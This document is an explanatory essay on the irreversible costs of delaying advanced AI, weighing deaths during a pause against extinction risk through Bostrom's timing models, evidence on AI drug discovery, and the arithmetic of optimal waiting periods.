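# Irreversible costs of delaying advanced AI development

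## What a delay is, and which of its costs cannot be recovered

Advanced AI may bring very large benefits, including cures for the diseases that now kill most people. It may also cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Some researchers and campaigners therefore want to slow or pause its development so that safety work can catch up. A delay is any postponement of advanced AI beyond the date it would otherwise arrive, whether it results from slowing, pausing or banning development. Delay also has costs, and later progress can make up for only some of them.

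### Costs that later growth can repay

The delayed rollout of a malaria vaccine shows the difference. Researchers randomly assigned 79 areas in three African countries to receive the vaccine starting in 2019 and 79 comparison areas to receive it later. Gavi, the international vaccine alliance, reports in *Major study confirms impact of the malaria vaccine* that the vaccine prevented roughly one in eight deaths. The delay gave researchers solid evidence of how many lives the vaccine saves, but some children in the comparison areas died who would have lived if they had been vaccinated earlier.

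Suppose such a vaccine reaches a whole country a year late. Parents miss work to nurse sick children, and output falls. The country can recover the lost output. An economy that misses one year of 2 percent growth returns to its old path after two years of 3 percent growth, and the families who lost income can be the ones who gain it later. But later growth cannot help a child who died during the delay. *Clinical and economic impact of the availability of innovative therapies*, a study of lung cancer treatments that five Latin American countries approved late, estimates the 114,477 lost years of life separately from the lost productivity.

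In a trivial sense, every loss from delay is irreversible. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008), gives the example of an oil project in Alaska that starts five years late. People don't get the oil when they otherwise would have, and nothing can change that afterwards. Under a stricter and more useful definition, a loss is irreversible only if no later gain restores it to the people who bore it, or to the total that could have existed. Death is irreversible in this sense, but the oil delay is not, because later income can compensate the buyers and sellers.

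Irreversible losses also differ in how they depend on the length of the delay. Deaths accumulate, so two years of waiting lead to roughly twice as many as one. Losses in space accumulate too, because the expansion of the universe steadily carries distant galaxies beyond the reach of anything that could leave Earth. Other losses happen all at once, when an opportunity closes. For example, a careful developer who is six months ahead of a reckless rival keeps a thin lead if it alone pauses for five months. If it pauses for seven, the rival passes it and may set the terms on which everyone else uses the technology, and a further year of pausing adds little to that particular loss. A yearly rate is therefore a fair way to describe the loss of lives and galaxies, but not the loss of a lead, which depends on whether the delay is longer than the lead.

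### Slowing, pausing, banning and giving up

Policies that delay AI differ mainly in how they end. A slowdown has no definite end, because development continues at a lower speed. Governments can slow AI without intending to. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) mentions chip export restrictions, taxes on data centres and employment laws that make layoffs harder, all of which would probably slow AI somewhat, whatever their purpose.

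A pause is a deliberate halt that is meant to end. The best-known proposal is a 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, which asked AI companies to stop for six months. A pause and the delay it causes can differ in length. Scott Alexander's *Pause For Thought* (2023) describes a debate held that year among people who were mostly worried about AI. It reports a common view that companies would need more than six months to prepare before training their next large model anyway. If so, the pause would have postponed nothing. Hardware would also have kept improving, so developers could have caught up in one jump when the pause ended. Alexander counts this as a danger because sudden progress leaves less opportunity to find and fix faults in weaker systems first.

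Some pauses end when a particular event occurs, not on a set date. A leading developer might stop just before deploying a dangerous system, use its lead for safety work, and resume when a rival draws near. A conditional ban goes further and prohibits a class of systems until developers meet some safety standard or a competent regulator exists. Nobody can say in advance how long such a ban will last. Bostrom thinks a conditional ban might be better in theory than an outright moratorium, but doubts that officials could write sensible criteria with enough precision. If the criteria are impossible to meet, the ban amounts to permanently abandoning the technology. Few people ask for that outright, and even the people behind the best-known call for a global ban seem, on Bostrom's reading, to want superintelligence eventually.

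Each of these calls for a different comparison. To estimate the losses from a slowdown or a dated pause, we assume that waiting delays the arrival of much the same AI, and add up the losses between the two dates. This works only if everyone waits. If one company pauses and its competitors do not, the pause may change who builds advanced AI but barely change when. For a conditional ban, the comparison is between a launch at today's level of risk and a safer launch at an unknown date. For abandonment, it is between launching and never launching. Even a strong argument that advanced AI is better than no advanced AI does not show that waiting five years would be a mistake, just as a patient who rightly prefers a dangerous operation to none may still do better to wait for a more skilful surgeon.

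All these comparisons also depend on an assumption about what would happen during the delay. Medicine would still improve without advanced AI. If ordinary research would produce a cure in ten years, and AI would have produced it in two, the delay is responsible for only eight years of deaths from that disease.

### Superintelligence and the risk of launching it

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human performance at nearly all intellectual tasks. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, matches people across nearly all of them. Bostrom does not define either term exactly because he thinks the argument about timing does not depend on exact definitions. Most of the benefits at issue would come from superintelligence, which on Bostrom's assumptions could speed up medical research enough to cure all diseases and reverse ageing. This is a conjecture about a technology that does not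 yet exist, and if it is too optimistic, the losses from delay are smaller.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or an event that permanently and drastically limits what humanity's descendants could achieve. If AI systems took lasting control of the world and kept humans alive in modest comfort, with no prospect of anything more, that could be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died.

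Launch risk is the probability that deploying superintelligence causes an existential catastrophe. In his 2026 models, Bostrom counts only human extinction, which matters when comparing his figures with other people's, because a 10 percent chance of extinction could coexist with a much higher chance that humans lose control but survive. He also treats the launch as a single moment, which makes it possible to ask when the best moment would be, though he acknowledges that it might really be a long series of advances and deployments.

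### Whose losses count

People who agree on all the probabilities can still disagree about delay if they differ about whose interests matter. On the person-affecting view, acts matter only for their effects on people who exist or will exist whatever we do. On the impersonal view, lives that will come about only if we act in a certain way also count.

In practice, the person-affecting view leaves out nearly all future people. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) explains that any act with large effects on the world also changes who meets whom and when they conceive, so different people come into existence. Hardly anyone in the far future would exist whichever choice we made, so the choice makes hardly anyone there better or worse off. Extinction is still very bad on this view, because it kills everyone alive, but the absence of later generations adds nothing to the harm. The view also doesn't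 describe what living people want. Many hope that humanity will outlast them, and a calculation that counts only the length and quality of their own lives leaves out that hope.

The two views lead to different conclusions in the following example. Suppose developers could launch superintelligence today with a launch risk of 10 percent, and ten more years of safety work would reduce this to 8 percent. Suppose also that a successful launch gives everyone then alive a very long and healthy life, and that no other catastrophe intervenes.

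Bostrom sets background mortality, the yearly chance that a person dies of ordinary causes before advanced AI arrives, at 2.5 percent, which corresponds to an average of 40 remaining years. At that rate, about 22 percent of the people alive today would die during the ten-year wait. Each person has a 90 percent chance of living to see the benefits if the launch is immediate. If it comes in ten years, the chance falls to about 72 percent, which is the 78 percent chance of surviving the wait times a 92 percent chance of then seeing the benefits. Someone who holds the person-affecting view should therefore want the launch now.

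Someone who holds the impersonal view should want to wait. New people are born during the ten years, and ten years is a negligible part of the future that a successful launch opens up, which could last for billions of years. The two extra percentage points of probability that this future happens at all matter far more. Bostrom estimated in 2003 that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth more than 10 million years of delay. By that estimate, a ten-year wait is worthwhile if it reduces the risk by a millionth of a percentage point.

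The two views sometimes agree. If the same ten years reduced launch risk from 50 percent to 10 percent, a person alive today would have a 50 percent chance of reaching the benefits with an immediate launch and about a 70 percent chance with a later one, so waiting would be better on both views. The views conflict when the initial risk is low or safety work is slow.

How much weight to give later benefits is a separate choice. A discount rate is the yearly percentage by which a benefit counts for less because it comes later. At 3 percent, a year of life a century from now counts for about one-twentieth of a year today, and an endless series of future years counts for only about 33. Bostrom considers discounting only in the sense that people care less about what is further off. His models account for the chance of dying before the benefit arrives separately, as mortality. For people alive today,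 discounting usually favours a later launch, because centuries of extra life lose most of their value while the nearer risk of dying at launch keeps nearly all of its weight. The effect reverses if life after a successful launch would be far better than life now, since an impatient person then loses more by putting off the improvement. The rate is decisive for the impersonal view. Bostrom's 2003 argument can accommodate some discounting, but at a constant 3 percent the distant future it relies on would count for almost nothing.

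Bostrom has written the best-known argument on each side of this division. In 2003 he concluded that people who want to maximise total welfare, including that of possible future lives, should put safety before speed. In a short final section of the same paper, he added that people who hold the person-affecting view should give weight to speed and balance the risk of dying of old age against the risk of extinction. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) puts numbers on that balance and finds that modest delays, or none, are often best for people now alive. Bostrom presents the two papers as answers to different questions. He left the impersonal analysis for future work, and in a preface to the forum version of the 2026 paper he warns that working out which timeline is best all things considered would mean taking other important factors into account.

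### Irreversible losses on both sides

Environmental law has long given special weight to irreversible harm. The Rio Declaration of 1992, for instance, tells governments not to use scientific uncertainty as a reason to put off cost-effective measures against "serious or irreversible damage". Both supporters and opponents of delaying AI could appeal to a rule like this, because extinction cannot be undone and neither can the deaths of people who were waiting for a cure.

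Sunstein found this difficulty in environmental policy itself. Cutting fossil fuel use may lead a country to rely more on nuclear power, which carries its own irreversible risks. In an earlier article, *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he notes that regulation can itself cause irreversible harm. A loss can also be irreversible without being important, such as the loss of a wisdom tooth. Sunstein concludes that when every option risks irreversible losses, the decision depends on how likely and how large each loss is.

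Bostrom makes a similar point about AI by comparing the development of superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient with severe heart disease. Surgery might kill the patient this week, but without it the disease will do so before long. He thinks this is a better model than Russian roulette, which other writers have used and which anyone can survive by declining to play. The comparison suits individuals better than it suits humanity, because each person will die but new people will replace them. A postponed launch can usually still take place later, for whoever is then alive, while extinction rules out every later choice. How much that difference should count again depends on whether the concern is for the species or for the people who would die during the wait.

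## Deaths and suffering while AI is delayed

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Bostrom gives the daily figure to show the deaths that continue if humanity goes without superintelligence. To estimate the harm from a delay, we need to know how many of these deaths advanced AI would prevent, and how soon.

Most people die of diseases that become more common with age. The World Health Organization estimates that noncommunicable diseases, which do not spread from person to person, killed at least 43 million people in 2021, accounting for about three-quarters of all deaths not caused by the pandemic. Heart disease, strokes and other circulatory diseases killed at least 19 million of them, cancer 10 million and chronic lung disease 4 million. About 18 million of the 43 million were under 70. Injuries kill more than 4 million people a year. The United Nations estimates that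 4.8 million children died before age five in 2023, nearly half of them in their first month.

AI would have to help these groups in different ways. Many of the children die of pneumonia, diarrhoea, malaria or complications of birth. Doctors can already prevent or treat most of these, so AI could help mainly by making care cheaper and easier to deliver. Dementia and many cancers have no cure, so someone has to discover one. Even then, an 85-year-old who recovers from cancer is likely to die of something else before long. A large and lasting fall in deaths would therefore need treatments that slow or reverse ageing. Bostrom expects superintelligence to produce them, but none exists today.

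The share of deaths that AI could prevent depends mostly on how capable AI becomes. Someone who expects it to remain a good research tool might guess a tenth, while someone who shares Bostrom's expectations would say nearly all. The calculations below use one half as an illustration, not a forecast.

Many patients around the age of 85 seem to value their remaining time highly, though some people would count a death at that age as a small loss. Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The people who made decisions for them underestimated how reluctant they were to give up time.

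### From an AI model to a patient

Before a more capable AI model can save lives, researchers have to use it to find a treatment, test the treatment in the laboratory, and then test it on patients. Drug trials usually run in three phases, starting with a safety test in a small group and ending with a large comparison against the existing treatment. A regulator must then approve the drug, factories must make it, and health services must pay for it and deliver it. AI has clearly sped up the early steps, but there is much less evidence that it has sped up the later ones.

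Discovery has changed the most. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, announced in September 2026 that its Claude model had found a potential successor to the gene-editing technique CRISPR, according to Hindustan Times' *AI companies want to become frontier scientific researchers*. Isomorphic Labs, a drug company that grew out of Google DeepMind, is developing 17 candidate molecules. Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist and FutureHouse's Robin generate hypotheses and analyse data. Blekhman notes in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that the two systems did in hours what usually takes a research team weeks or months, and that Robin identified a candidate treatment for a leading cause of blindness.

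Rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, is the furthest along of the drugs whose target and molecule both came from AI. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico took 18 months to go from identifying the target to choosing a drug candidate. Singh (2026), in *AI in drug discovery*, puts the usual time at three to four years.

The gains are smaller in the laboratory. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for *AI in Science* (2026), and the scientists said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. They put most of that time back into research, but nearly half also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses (Gamble, *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, 2026). AI speeds up computation and analysis, so work piles up at the next steps, physical experiments and checking results. Ten researchers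 and engineers interviewed for Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) faced the same problem, and *Conjecture Machines* treats how to validate AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for policymakers and funders.

*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT. Of those who answered a survey, 98 percent expected AI to increase the rate of discovery in their field. So far, more than half of the full group's scientific use has been for reading and writing. Both studies come from companies that sell AI, and they measure hours saved, habits and expectations, not discoveries.

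Some fields have hardly any bottleneck of this kind. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) gives the example of theoretical computer science, where software can check a proof automatically and researchers can move straight to the next idea. There is no comparable way to check whether a drug preserves a patient's lungs over a year.

The later history of rentosertib shows the difference. In June 2025 researchers published a trial of 71 patients, whose lung capacity improved more at higher doses. Insilico began the final phase in the autumn of 2026, according to City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part*. Doctors at 47 sites in China will treat 320 patients for 52 weeks each, and the study should run until the end of 2029. It should therefore end four and a half years after the small trial was published, which is three times as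 long as the discovery stage took. AI saved about two years at the start but has not visibly shortened any stage since.

No drug discovered or designed by AI had full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as of October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug that the FDA should decide on in early 2027. Whether it counts as an AI drug is disputed, because the company that discovered it combined machine learning with physics-based simulation.

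It is also unclear whether AI-designed drugs succeed more often. City News Service cites a 2024 analysis in which 80 to 90 percent of them passed the first phase, well above the industry average, but only about 40 percent passed the second, which the analysts considered no better than usual. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* gives a second-phase rate of 45 percent for companies built around AI, against 29 percent for the industry. The two rates for AI drugs are similar, so most of the disagreement is about the industry rate, and both are based on few drugs. There have also been clear failures. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, mentions a treatment for the nerve disease ALS that Verge Genomics found with AI and that did not get beyond an early trial.

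If the more favourable figures are right, the share of drug candidates that succeed in second-phase trials would rise from 29 to 45 percent. With nothing else changed, the share that win approval would rise from about 12 to about 19 percent. Patients would get about 50 percent more new drugs, but each one would take as long to reach them as it does now.

Simulated trials might also save time. In July 2026, BioinvestGPT, a company in Copenhagen, gave Reuters its predictions for several large trials before the results were known. Five of the first six were correct, according to KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials*. The company was wrong about a heart drug, which it had expected to work. Six trials are a very small sample, and coin tosses would do at least as well about one time in nine. If the method holds up, it could matter more than faster molecule design, because drug companies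 spend about $140 billion a year on human trials and most candidates fail.

Even better drugs take time to approve and deliver. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, gives the example of the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine. Even in a pandemic, when everyone was trying to hurry, almost a month passed between the announcement of the vaccine's final trial results and the FDA meeting on its emergency use, possibly in part because the agency must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. Patients can wait much longer for a drug that already exists, as with the late lung cancer approvals in Latin America described in the previous section.

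AI might reach patients sooner through diagnosis, since a correct diagnosis can lead straight to a treatment already on the market. In October 2026 the journal *Science* published a study of MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system that its developer, Microsoft AI, presents in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). The system starts from a patient's first complaint, asks questions, orders tests and revises its list of possible diseases. On 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it was right 83.2 percent of the time, against 36.1 percent for generalist physicians who could consult reference works. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* also reports a comparison on 325 emergency cases, where the scores were 80.3 and 46.8 percent. The system's tests cost between a third and a half as much as the physicians'.

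These are large differences, but they come from written case files. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* lists several limits. The emergency cases include only patients with an identifiable complaint and a final diagnosis. When a file had no answer to a question, another program could make up a plausible one. Clinicians who reviewed 71 of the files corrected the recorded diagnosis in 13 of them, so some diagnoses in the other files may also be wrong. Most importantly, the study measured correct diagnoses, not whether patients lived longer. Microsoft plans a study with real patients at a Boston hospital.

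### A century of medical progress in a decade

All of this concerns AI far weaker than superintelligence. The best-known forecast of what stronger systems could do in medicine comes from Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, where he predicted that powerful AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. Those 5 to 10 years begin when the AI arrives, so delaying it would delay the whole period.

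Amodei argued that clinical trials are slow partly because most drugs work only slightly, and that an obviously effective treatment gets through faster, as the COVID vaccines did. The statistics support part of this, since the number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the drug's effect. A drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. But a strong effect does not make a slow disease progress any faster, and doctors still have to follow patients long enough to find rare or late side effects. Ageing may be the hardest case, since it takes many years to show directly that a treatment lengthens life. To approve one sooner, regulators would have to accept some earlier measurement as a substitute.

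MacAskill and Moorhouse reach a similar forecast for technology as a whole. Human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, while the total amount of thinking that AI systems can do is growing hundreds of times faster. Once AI contributes as much as human researchers do, total research effort should grow very quickly, and they expect a century of progress in less than a decade. They expect a smaller speed-up where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development. The economics writer Noah Smith is more optimistic in Noahpinion's *A golden age of science is coming*. He argues that the number of capable researchers will no longer limit science, because companies can build data centres to add AI researchers, which can work on many questions at once.

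Adding researchers does not help much if the slow step is elsewhere. Developing a drug can take up to 15 years. Suppose that discovery and laboratory work take five of these, and trials and approval take ten. If AI made discovery and laboratory work ten times faster, patients would get the drug after ten and a half years instead of 15. A tenfold speed-up of the whole process, to a year and a half, would require shorter trials as well.

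Critics doubt that computers can replace much of this testing soon. Michael Levitt, who shared the 2013 Nobel Prize in chemistry for computer models of molecules, told an audience in Shanghai in 2026 that there are good models for atoms and proteins but "we don't have good computer models for patients". People differ in their genes, surroundings and response to treatment, and researchers lack the data to predict all these differences. City News Service reports that an August 2026 review in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* found that clinically meaningful improvements from AI were still lacking.

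The disagreement is mostly about whether much better AI could shorten testing on people, either by finding treatments with very large effects or by modelling patients well enough to skip some trials. Evidence from today's drugs does little to settle this, but it does suggest that the first years after superintelligence arrives would bring many more candidate drugs than cures, unless regulators and hospitals change how they work.

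### The arithmetic of a year's delay

Suppose AI would eventually prevent half of the 62 million yearly deaths. The share it prevents starts at zero and rises by 10 percentage points a year until it reaches 50 percent, where it stays. If this rise starts a year later, the share is 10 percentage points lower in each of the five years when it would have been rising. That is 6.2 million more deaths a year, or 31 million in total. After that, AI prevents 50 percent of deaths with or without the delay.

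The speed of the rise does not affect this total. If AI took 50 years to reach the same level, the yearly difference would be one percentage point for 50 years. As long as yearly deaths and the final share stay the same, the loss equals yearly deaths times the share that AI would eventually prevent times the length of the delay.

| Share of deaths AI would eventually prevent | Deaths from a one-year delay | Deaths from a ten-year delay |
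|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 6 million | 62 million |
| One half | 31 million | 310 million |
| All | 62 million | 620 million |

Slow clinical trials do not by themselves reduce the number of deaths caused by a delay in AI. If every treatment takes ten years to get from the laboratory to the patient, a one-year delay leads to just as many deaths as it would if treatments reached patients immediately, but the deaths come ten years later. They are easy to miss because a pause could lead to millions of deaths even if nobody died for want of AI while it lasted.

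Slow trials give ordinary research more time to find ways to prevent the deaths that advanced AI could prevent. If it could already prevent a fifth of them by the time AI's treatments arrived, a year's delay would lead to about 25 million deaths instead of 31 million. Even in a long delay, these additional deaths would stop once ordinary research found the same treatments.

The totals also depend on what it means to prevent a death. A man who avoids a heart attack at 80 and dies of cancer at 83 has gained three years. He might have gained many centuries if, as Bostrom assumes, medicine could restore everyone to the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds. Either case counts as one prevented death in the table. Deaths also cannot stay halved permanently unless people live longer, because people who avoid one cause of death soon die of another. The figure of 31 million therefore depends on something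 like treatments for ageing, or else it describes a temporary drop.

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher who opposes a pause, has argued that delaying medical discoveries by a decade could contribute to the premature deaths of around a billion people alive today. This seems too high. At the current rate, 620 million people will die of any cause in ten years. If yearly deaths rise to about 74 million by 2035 as the world's population grows and ages, the average will be 68 million a year, or 680 million over the decade, a figure Barnett has also used. To reach a billion, AI would have to prevent 100 million deaths a year, about 60 percent more than now occur.

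The estimate is thus about one and a half times too high even if AI would prevent every death, and about three times too high if it would prevent half. Yearly deaths may eventually rise to 100 million, and Barnett could reach a billion by assuming that AI's benefits arrive only then. But many of those dying by then would be people who aren't born yet, and ordinary research would have had decades to produce the same benefits. If AI would prevent half of all deaths, the corrected estimate is still about 340 million, roughly the population of the United States.

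### Illness, poverty and farmed animals

Many conditions that AI might cure, such as arthritis, depression and blindness, do most of their harm through suffering rather than death. Delaying a cure by a year means another year of suffering for everyone who has the condition. Whether this harm counts as irreversible depends on what happens to the patient afterwards. Someone who waits an extra year for a cure and then enjoys decades of good health has arguably gained more than they lost, but someone who dies in pain during the wait never gets that compensation.

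Poverty can do children lasting harm. The World Bank estimates that roughly 800 million people live on less than three dollars a day, and about 150 million children under five are too short for their age, mostly because of poor nutrition and repeated infections. Children rarely make up all the growth they miss in their first two years, even if their families later become much richer. If AI made food, medicine and schooling much cheaper, a delay would leave some children with permanent harm. It is less certain that the gains would reach these families quickly, because that would depend on governments and on who owns the technology. Many of the measures that would help them are already cheap and available.

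The losses from delay fall unevenly. Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor have the most to gain from an early launch and the least to lose. The old and the sick are also less able to wait. A 25-year-old can wait ten years at little risk, but many 85-year-olds would die before the treatment arrived. Even so, an old woman may put her grandchildren's interests above her own and prefer a later, safer launch.

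Bostrom also mentions animal suffering, though he does not include it in his models. People slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, most of them chickens that live for about six weeks. If AI led to cheap meat without slaughter, a one-year delay would mean tens of billions more animals are farmed, none of which would live long enough to benefit when the change came. But AI could also make intensive farming cheaper and so increase the number of farmed animals. Without a reason to expect one outcome over the other, we cannot say whether a delay would be bad for animals.

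### Saving the same people during a pause

Many supporters of a pause want to stop only the most powerful general systems, so medical AI and the use of existing models could continue. If these could prevent 20 percent of deaths and superintelligence would raise this to 50 percent, a one-year pause on frontier systems would lead to about 19 million additional deaths rather than 31 million.

Some evidence supports this reply. Codreanu and colleagues counted more than 2,600 specialised scientific models, including ones that predict the shapes of proteins or help to discover materials. Rentosertib reached its final trial without superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that specialised systems, or medical progress unrelated to AI, could in principle produce effective treatments for ageing, which would make a much longer wait acceptable. In his example, the rate of age-related decline falls by 90 percent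 within five years. Waiting 50 years would then carry about as much risk of death as waiting less than ten years does now, because the first five years would count in full and each of the remaining 45 would count for only a tenth as much.

But he doubts this will happen quickly, because new treatments still need trials and time to spread around the world. Medical AI is also hard to separate from the rest. Codreanu and colleagues found that scientists use general models, mostly for analysis, coding and writing, alongside specialised models for predictions in a particular field. Anthropic found its possible successor to CRISPR with a general model. A pause on new general models would leave scientists with the current ones, which are already very useful, but the specialised tools would improve less with each further year. Lawmakers would also have to define which systems count as medical, and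 a loose definition would let companies continue frontier development under another name, while a strict one could stop useful research.

A delay in development may also delay treatment by less than the same amount. If every drug takes ten years to reach patients after its discovery, a year's delay in discovery makes patients wait a year longer. But laboratories and hospitals may already have more promising ideas than they can test. They could then work through those ideas during a pause, and a year without new ones would delay treatment much less. The growing backlogs in the survey by Codreanu and colleagues suggest that many laboratories are in this position. Governments could also use the time to expand trials. One obstacle is finding suitable patients, and AI that searches medical records could already help with that, according to *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*.

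The value of a backlog depends on the drug candidates in it, though, and most of those now waiting will fail, since only about 12 percent of candidates win approval. A better AI model might pick out the ones that work or propose much better ones, in which case patients would be worse off for the pause even though every laboratory was busy. The backlog therefore probably reduces the number of deaths from a delay, but nobody has measured by how much.

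Faster clinical trials would save many people whether or not AI development pauses. In the autumn of 2026, US health regulators announced measures to speed them up. Governments could have both faster trials and faster AI, so the lives saved by faster trials offset the harm of a pause only if the pause leads governments to speed up trials when they otherwise would not have. The same is true of spending more on malaria vaccines or other treatments that work now.

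A more radical idea is cryonics, in which technicians cool a person's body or brain to a very low temperature soon after legal death, in the hope that future medicine can revive them. If this worked and were cheap enough for everyone, many deaths during a delay would be reversible, and the patients would just wait longer for their cure. So far only a few hundred people have undergone the procedure, and nobody has been revived. To work, it would also have to preserve the brain structures that hold a person's memories and character, and it is not known whether current methods do.

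## How long people alive today should be willing to wait

Anyone alive today who wants a long life may die before superintelligence arrives if it comes late, or be killed by it if it comes early. In February 2026, Bostrom published a series of models for weighing these two risks from the person-affecting view.

### Launching now or never

The simplest model compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it. Bostrom assumes the average person would live 40 more years without superintelligence, which is roughly world life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). With superintelligence, he assumes that medicine would hold everyone's yearly chance of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That chance is about 0.07 percent, mostly from accidents and other external causes. If it stayed constant, people would live for about 1,400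 years on average.

If a launch kills everyone with probability x, the average person can expect (1 − x) × 1,400 more years, which is more than 40 years as long as x is below about 97 percent. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban, called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom answers that everyone also dies if nobody builds it. His comparison with heart surgery rests on this reasoning, since an operation that will probably kill the patient can still be worthwhile if success brings enough extra years.

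The threshold is much lower if AI does less for medicine. If it adds only 20 years, so that people can expect 60 more years instead of 40, launching lengthens the average life only when the risk is below 33 percent. In Bostrom's tables, the threshold rises to 67 percent if each of those 60 years is twice as good as a year now, and to 93 percent if each is ten times as good.

None of these figures shows that anyone should launch today, because a launch in five years might be better still.

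### When the risk is low enough

In the next model, safety work reduces launch risk by a fixed percentage each year, and people choose when to stop waiting. Suppose the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, to 18 percent after one year and 16.2 percent after two. At the start, the risk falls at a rate of about 2.1 percentage points a year, which is the gain from waiting. Meanwhile, 2.5 percent of people die each year, and 80 percent of them would have survived an immediate launch, so the loss from waiting is 2.0 points a year. The gain is slightly larger, so it is worth waiting a little longer.

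The gain shrinks as the risk falls, and at some point it no longer covers the cost. To find this point, let m0 be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), m1 the death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), r the continuous rate at which risk falls, and p the current risk. A fall of 10 percent a year corresponds to an r of about 0.105. Waiting improves the chance of a successful launch at the rate r × p. It also gives people some ordinary life in the meantime, but a year of that is worth only 1/1,400 of what a successful launch brings, which is m1. The cost of waiting is m0 × (1 − p). The gain and the cost are equal when

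p = (m0 − m1) / (m0 + r)

and people who want the longest expected life should launch once the risk has fallen to this level. For a fall of 10 percent a year, the threshold is 18.6 percent. A starting risk of 20 percent reaches it in about eight months, and a starting risk of 50 percent in 9.4 years. The table gives the threshold and the best wait for other rates, using Bostrom's assumptions.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk starts at 5% | At 20% | At 50% | At 80% |
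|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69.3% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 18.6% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Very slow and very fast safety progress both lead to short waits. If a 50 percent risk falls by only 1 percent a year, waiting gains about half a percentage point a year and loses 1.25, so it is better not to wait at all. If the risk falls by 50 percent a year, it is worth waiting until the risk is very low, which takes less than four years. For a starting risk of 50 percent, the longest wait is about 9.6 years, when the risk falls by 7 or 8 percent a year. Waits of several decades occur only when the risk starts very high and falls slowly. For a starting risk of 95 percent that falls by 1 percent a year, the formula gives a wait of 31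 years, although the published table has 14.3, apparently a misprint.

One reader of the paper worried that the wait would never end, since next year's population will also have about 40 years left and could choose the same delay again. The formula avoids this problem because next year's population would use the same threshold, and the risk would be a year closer to it.

### How much the assumptions matter

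The exact figure of 1,400 years hardly matters as long as it is large, although several readers called it arbitrary. If people never died after a successful launch, the threshold for a 10 percent yearly fall in risk would rise only from 18.6 to 19.2 percent. Whether AI can treat ageing matters much more. If AI adds only 20 years of life, the threshold falls to 6.4 percent, and a starting risk of 20 percent justifies a wait of almost 11 years instead of eight months.

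The constant death rate of 2.5 percent also makes a large difference. It gives the right average of 40 remaining years, but it places too many deaths early. About 62 million of the world's 8.2 billion people, or less than 0.8 percent, die each year. In the model, 22 percent of people would die within ten years, but in reality only about 8 percent of those now alive are likely to. Most people alive today are young or middle-aged, and most of their deaths are decades away.

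We can weigh the benefits and harms of waiting in the same way using the real death rate. If risk falls by 10 percent a year, the threshold is about 6 percent today and rises slowly as the people now alive grow older. A starting risk of 20 percent would justify a wait of nine or ten years. The difference is smaller with faster safety work. If risk falls by 50 percent a year, the wait increases from 2.6 years to a little over four. People who share all of Bostrom's other assumptions should therefore be willing to wait longer than his tables suggest, sometimes much longer.

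### Impatience, better lives and caution

The basic model gives a year of life in the distant future the same value as next year. Bostrom then adds three complications, each on top of the last. The table shows what happens when risk falls by 10 percent a year.

| Model | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Future years discounted at 3% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
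| Life after launch also twice as good | none | 6.7 years |
| Extra years also worth less and less | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting future years of life reduces the gain from a successful launch. At 3 percent a year, an expected 1,400 years counts for about 33 and an expected 40 counts for about 18, so success is worth less than twice what people already have, instead of 35 times as much. If the only choice is between launching now and never, the acceptable risk falls from 97 to 44 percent. Discounting changes the best launch date most when safety work is slow. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 1 percent a year, the best choice changes from launching at once to waiting 29 years. If the risk falls by only 0.1 percent a year, the best wait is 142 years, and at the model's death rate, fewer than 3 percent of the people now alive would live to see the launch.

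A better life after launch has the opposite effect, but only up to a point, because people killed by the launch never get that life. With a 3 percent discount rate and a 10 percent yearly fall in risk, the threshold is 15 percent if life after launch is no better than now, and 25 percent if it is twice as good. The threshold never rises above 34 percent, however good life after launch is.

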